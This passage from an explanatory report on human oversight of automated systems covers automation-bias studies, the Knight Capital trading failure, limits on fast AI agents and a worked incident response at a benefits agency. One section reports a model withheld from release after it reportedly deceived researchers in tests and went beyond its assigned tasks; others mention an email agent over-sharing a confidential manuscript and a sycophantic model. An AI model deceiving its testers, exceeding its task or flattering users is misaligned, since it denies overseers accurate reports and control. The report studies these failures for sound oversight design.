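- time to act before the harm is done;
- a control that works, and that somebody has tried recently;
- a fallback, so that the work can continue some other way;
- no penalty for stopping the system in good faith when nothing was wrong.

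If one of these conditions is missing, the others can be useless. The loan officers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed could see that a refusal ignored a customer's medical emergency, but had no authority to change it. The operator in Tempe had the authority to stop the car and a working brake, but looked up too late to use them.

Managers easily forget the last item on the list. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who sees a problem pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they can't fix the problem within the time allowed for that step, so a false alarm usually means only that the team leader takes a short walk. A false alarm at the benefits agency can be just as minor. If the head of claims holds back one day's refusal letters, about 31 people get their letters a day late, and most of those refusals were correct.

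### Whether overseers catch mistakes

Someone with the power to intervene must first notice the mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought the policies could do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and submit that evidence to public review.

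*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Green and Yiling Chen gave people the files of defendants awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, seeing the score widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

Later experiments have measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led them to change their minds about whether the share was above 25 per cent. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38, about 7 per cent of all assessments. That figure understates the danger of a wrong suggestion, because the 560 assessments include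 those in which the AI was right. Time pressure didn't make the experts abandon correct judgements more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people followed wrong advice from an AI, and found a rate of 9.0 per cent among members of the American public and 3.9 per cent among cadets at the West Point military academy. People can also miss a problem because the AI didn't flag it, but the experiment did not test for that.

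The strength of automation bias seems to depend on who is doing the work. *A Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, and gave them problems in which they had no stake. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did a task from their own jobs. This is reassuring about a pathologist who cares about the diagnosis and has time to think, but less so about a caseworker with a daily quota of files, who has some of the same reasons to hurry as someone paid by the task.

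### Overseers of a biased system

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the largest recent test of oversight as a safeguard against discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Germany and Italy. Each made twelve choices between two applicants for a loan or a job. About a third had no AI advice, about a third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which system they had.

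Participants were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one, and they rated the two as equally fair. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women, choosing the woman about 54 per cent of the time when the applicants were otherwise alike. The fair system removed this preference, while the generic system reversed it, most clearly among male participants, and also led people to choose fewer Italians.

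Yet even when a system strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. An earlier paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, therefore concludes that they showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This reluctance reduced their earnings. In the lending task, applicants repaid an average of 110 points to participants who had the generic system's help and 109 to those without AI. Always following the system would have earned participants 120.

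These results can both hold, because even a slight influence can cause discrimination if it always favours the same group. An overseer may reject much of the system's advice and still choose more men and more Germans than she would have alone. She could not see this in any single decision. Somebody would have to add up the outcomes, as Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations do.

The experiment was limited because the stakes were a few euros and participants never learned how their choices had turned out. The system's lead over the humans may also be exaggerated, because the researchers did not test the system on separate data. But later interviews with thirteen participants suggest that real workplaces would not be much better. These participants generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

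The law gives overseers little guidance. The EU AI Act says that people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that nobody can tell whether an overseer was biased without knowing the right answer, and people disagree about what a fair hiring decision would be. It is also unclear whether the employer's overseer has to accept the provider's definition of fairness. The employer should settle which definition applies before asking anyone to enforce it.

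### Designs that help people notice

Green's criticism is strongest against policies that appoint an overseer and do nothing else. Some arrangements help people catch mistakes. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing it. Explanations can make over-reliance worse, because a fluent reason is persuasive whether or not it is correct. They help when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. If the benefits software lists March earnings of 3,200 dollars as the reason for refusing a claim and shows the payslip, a caseworker can check that in seconds, which she could not do with a paragraph about the claimant's "overall financial profile".

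The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they had a favourable attitude to AI. The agency therefore makes automation bias worse if approving the software's refusal takes one click and overturning it takes a two-page form.

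A more accurate system can make the overseer's job harder, because people can miss more errors when errors are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Airports deal with this by projecting false images of weapons onto baggage scans, which keeps staff alert and shows how often they miss something. The benefits agency could do the same by mixing 20 old files with known mistakes into a caseworker's pile over a few months. If she catches 15, the agency has some evidence that its checks find about three quarters of wrongful refusals. Her extra reading would cost about 300 dollars and produce the sort of evidence Green wanted from agencies.

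### Intervention as a job for managers

People avoid a stop button if pressing it causes a lot of trouble. Thomas Herrmann, an information scientist at Ruhr University Bochum, gives the example of automatic emergency brakes in trucks. When a car joins the motorway close in front of a truck, the brakes may come on unnecessarily. Some drivers switch the system off at junctions and then forget to switch it on again. Herrmann proposes a button that would pause the system briefly before it resumes by itself.

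*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) argues that people should be able to change what an automated system does for a limited time or in a single case, see that the change has taken effect, and undo it. Herrmann calls this intervenability and argues that providing it is partly a management task. Managers have to decide who may intervene and when, inform others who will be affected, and support staff who reject the AI's output. In one of his examples, a plant operator ignores an AI's warning that a pump is about to fail, because she wants to find out how reliable the warnings are and has a spare ready. Few employees would try this unless they knew their manager would defend them if the pump broke.

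Managers also need records of interventions. If drivers press the pause button at every junction, somebody should change the braking system so that they no longer need to.

Herrmann's account is conceptual. He knows of no complete system designed this way, and says laboratory tests would be difficult because people intervene mostly in rare situations that are hard to reproduce. The automatic return to normal operation also suits some systems better than others. Emergency brakes protect people, so they should come back on if the driver forgets to reactivate them. But benefits software that has started refusing valid claims should stay restricted until somebody shows it is safe.

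### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A 2012 trading failure at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, shows how much harm an automated system can do while its owners look for the fault. No AI was involved. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which the firm accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

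Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not test whether the function still worked. In July 2012 the firm installed new software that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. The technician who copied the software to the router's eight servers missed one, and nobody checked the work.

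From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and could not detect when to stop. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had accidentally bought $3.5 billion of shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, about $10 million per minute of trading.

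Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, early enough to prevent most of the loss. But Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The technology team tried to find the cause while the router kept trading. It then removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight rolled back its software when it should have disconnected the router. Disconnecting it would have worked whatever the cause, but a rollback succeeds only if the firm knows which version is faulty.

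The SEC identified several missing controls. A second technician could have checked the installation. The router could have compared the orders going out with those coming in. An automatic control could have blocked new orders once the firm's total exposure passed a limit. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop the trading, and the screen staff were watching didn't display it. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a cut-off tied to that limit would have stopped the router almost at once.

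Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. The firm fixed that desk's system but did not consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. According to the SEC (2013), Knight paid a penalty of 12 million dollars, far less than it had lost in the later failure.

The 97 emails look more damning now than they would have that morning, when they were presumably a few among many automated messages. Someone could have decided in advance that any error message from the router before the market opened would go to a named engineer. Telling staff to read every email would not have been realistic.

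### When a person is too slow

AI agents can also act faster than anyone can supervise them. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with the research leader's email agent. A sceptic could conclude that human oversight of fast agents is a pretence.

Because AI agents act quickly, it is unrealistic to expect someone to step in at the last moment. People can still decide beforehand what an agent may do, which actions must wait, and what will stop it automatically.

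Limits on what an agent may do work however fast it acts, because they don't depend on someone noticing a problem. In another example from Baum and colleagues, the research leader's agent emails her unpublished manuscript to colleagues who ask for it. The agent has a good reason each time, but after half a dozen emails a confidential paper is in circulation. She could let the agent send a manuscript to one outside person and require it to ask her before sending it to a second. Such a rule is safer if software outside the agent enforces it, since the agent may misread an instruction.

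A delay helps when an act is hard to reverse but not urgent. An email program can hold each message for ten minutes, and the benefits agency can hold refusal letters until the next morning while sending approvals at once. A delay achieves nothing if nobody checks what is being held, and it is unsuitable for urgent acts such as braking a car.

Automatic cut-offs catch sudden changes. The benefits software normally refuses about 31 claims a day. If it had to stop at 50 refusals in a day, and claims arrived evenly, chance alone would trigger the cut-off about once in twenty years. An update that doubled the refusals would trigger it on almost any day. But an update that caused six more wrongful refusals a day would probably not trigger it for weeks, so the agency would still need its monthly audit and the audit's tolerance.

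Designers must also make sure that the automatic response is itself safe. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after some collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The sceptic is right about acts that are both urgent and irreversible. Nobody can supervise them as they happen, and delaying them would defeat their purpose. The organisation has to decide beforehand, based on tests, whether to let the system perform them at all.

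### A model that OpenAI did not release

A system is much easier to stop before anyone depends on it. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that on 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release a new model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The company had planned to launch it in October. Drawing on a Wall Street Journal report, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers during internal tests and had gone beyond the tasks they gave it. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, which is also where deception is hardest to catch.

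Unlike Knight, OpenAI had weeks to decide, no customers using the model, and a fallback in GPT-6 Astra, which it had launched earlier that month. By contrast, people were already using the sycophantic version of GPT-4o when OpenAI withdrew it.

The decision is good evidence that a company can abandon a valuable product because of a test result. It is weaker evidence of how strict OpenAI's standard is, because outsiders don't know what result the model needed or how far it fell short. Stopping a model before release also doesn't prevent harm during testing, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

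### The first day after a failure

At nine on a Tuesday morning, a caseworker at a benefits agency notices two refusals with the same mistake. In both, the software counted two weeks' pay as one week's, doubling the claimant's calculated weekly income. She suspects the update the agency installed ten working days ago.

She tells the head of claims, who immediately holds all refusal letters. Neither of them knows yet how far the problem extends, so a broad stop makes sense, and it does little harm. By noon, the systems manager has found that the fault affects only people paid fortnightly, who make about 100 claims a week. The head of claims gives those claims to caseworkers, who need about 33 hours a week to handle them, and lets the software continue with the rest. The agency can manage this because it kept two caseworkers' jobs when it launched the software.

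Before anyone rolls back the update, the systems manager saves the faulty version, its settings and its logs, because the rollback might destroy the evidence of what went wrong and whom it affected. He also runs the old version on the agency's test claims, so that the agency doesn't repeat Knight's mistake. Someone else writes down what people learned, what they decided and when.

The agency then has to find everyone affected without waiting for complaints, since few claimants appeal. During those ten days it decided about 200 claims from people paid fortnightly. Four caseworkers can read all of them in a little over two days, for about 3,000 dollars. They should read the approvals as well as the refusals, because some people may have been underpaid rather than refused. Suppose they find 60 people wrongly refused and 40 underpaid.

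The duty caseworker phones anyone facing eviction on the first day. The others get a letter as soon as someone has checked their file. The letter should say plainly that the agency misread their payslip, how much it owes them and when they will receive the money. They shouldn't have to appeal, because the agency already knows it was wrong.

Paying the missing benefit may not cover the whole loss. If a claimant paid a late fee on her rent because the agency refused her claim, the agency should reimburse her. If she has lost her flat, money alone will not be enough, and the agency should help her find another. These payments may exceed what the law requires, but they are a fair consequence of choosing to use the software, and they make the cost of its mistakes visible in the agency's accounts.

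The agency might reply that the vendor caused the fault and should pay. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often less able to prevent the harm. It also warned that gaps in regulation will leave some people harmed by AI without redress. Both are reasons for the agency to pay claimants first and recover the money from the vendor afterwards, if the contract allows it, so that claimants do not have to wait while the two organisations argue.

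By the end of the day, the head of claims has reported the fault to the director and to the vendor, which can warn its other customers. The agency should also tell any regulator it is legally required to inform. In the EU, deployers will have to both suspend a high-risk system that presents a risk and inform the regulator.

### What people lose while the system is off

Switching the software off completely would have been worse for most claimants. The two spare caseworkers could decide only a quarter of incoming claims. After one week, some 577 people would be waiting, about 470 of them entitled to money, whereas the fault was harming about 50 people a week. A wrongful refusal does more damage than a week's delay, but some of the 470 would be unable to pay their rent, and the backlog would grow every week.

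A complete stop is more reasonable if nobody knows which claims are affected, or if the fault affects all of them. Even then, the agency might let the software approve claims and have people check the refusals. Some approvals would be wrong, but the agency could choose not to demand the money back from people who had answered its questions honestly.

An organisation that has no fallback may keep a harmful system running because stopping it would be worse. That can be the right choice at the time, but it doesn't excuse whoever dismissed the staff who could have done the work by hand. Organisations can find out whether they have a usable fallback by practising. The benefits agency could decide every claim by hand for one day a year and see how many its caseworkers finish.

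### Who may restart the software

After a week, people start asking when the software will be back. The head of claims has a growing workload, and the vendor has its reputation to protect, so neither should decide alone. The director could decide after the internal auditor examines the evidence. At a small firm, someone who did not choose the software could examine the evidence instead.

The agency should set the conditions before the vendor delivers its repair. They might be these:

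1. The systems manager can reproduce the fault in the saved version and show that it is gone from the new one.
2. The new version passes the agency's usual test on 2,000 claims, and reads the pay correctly in another 300 claims from people paid fortnightly.
3. The agency has changed the check that failed to catch the faulty update.
4. Caseworkers have found and paid everyone affected.

The extra test takes about ten hours, because a caseworker only has to compare a figure with a payslip. If the software still misread 1 per cent of these payslips, it would have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing. The last condition gives the people who want the software back a reason to pay claimants quickly, though it has nothing to do with whether the software works.

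The agency should restart the system in stages, because a vendor can install a repair that doesn't fully fix the problem, as Waymo's later school bus violations showed. For the first month, a caseworker could read every refusal of someone paid fortnightly before the letter goes out, which would be about 20 files a week.

If nobody can explain the fault, the software should not decide these claims again, even if it passes the test, because the agency wouldn't know what else to test for. Two caseworkers can keep deciding 100 claims a week by hand for as long as necessary.
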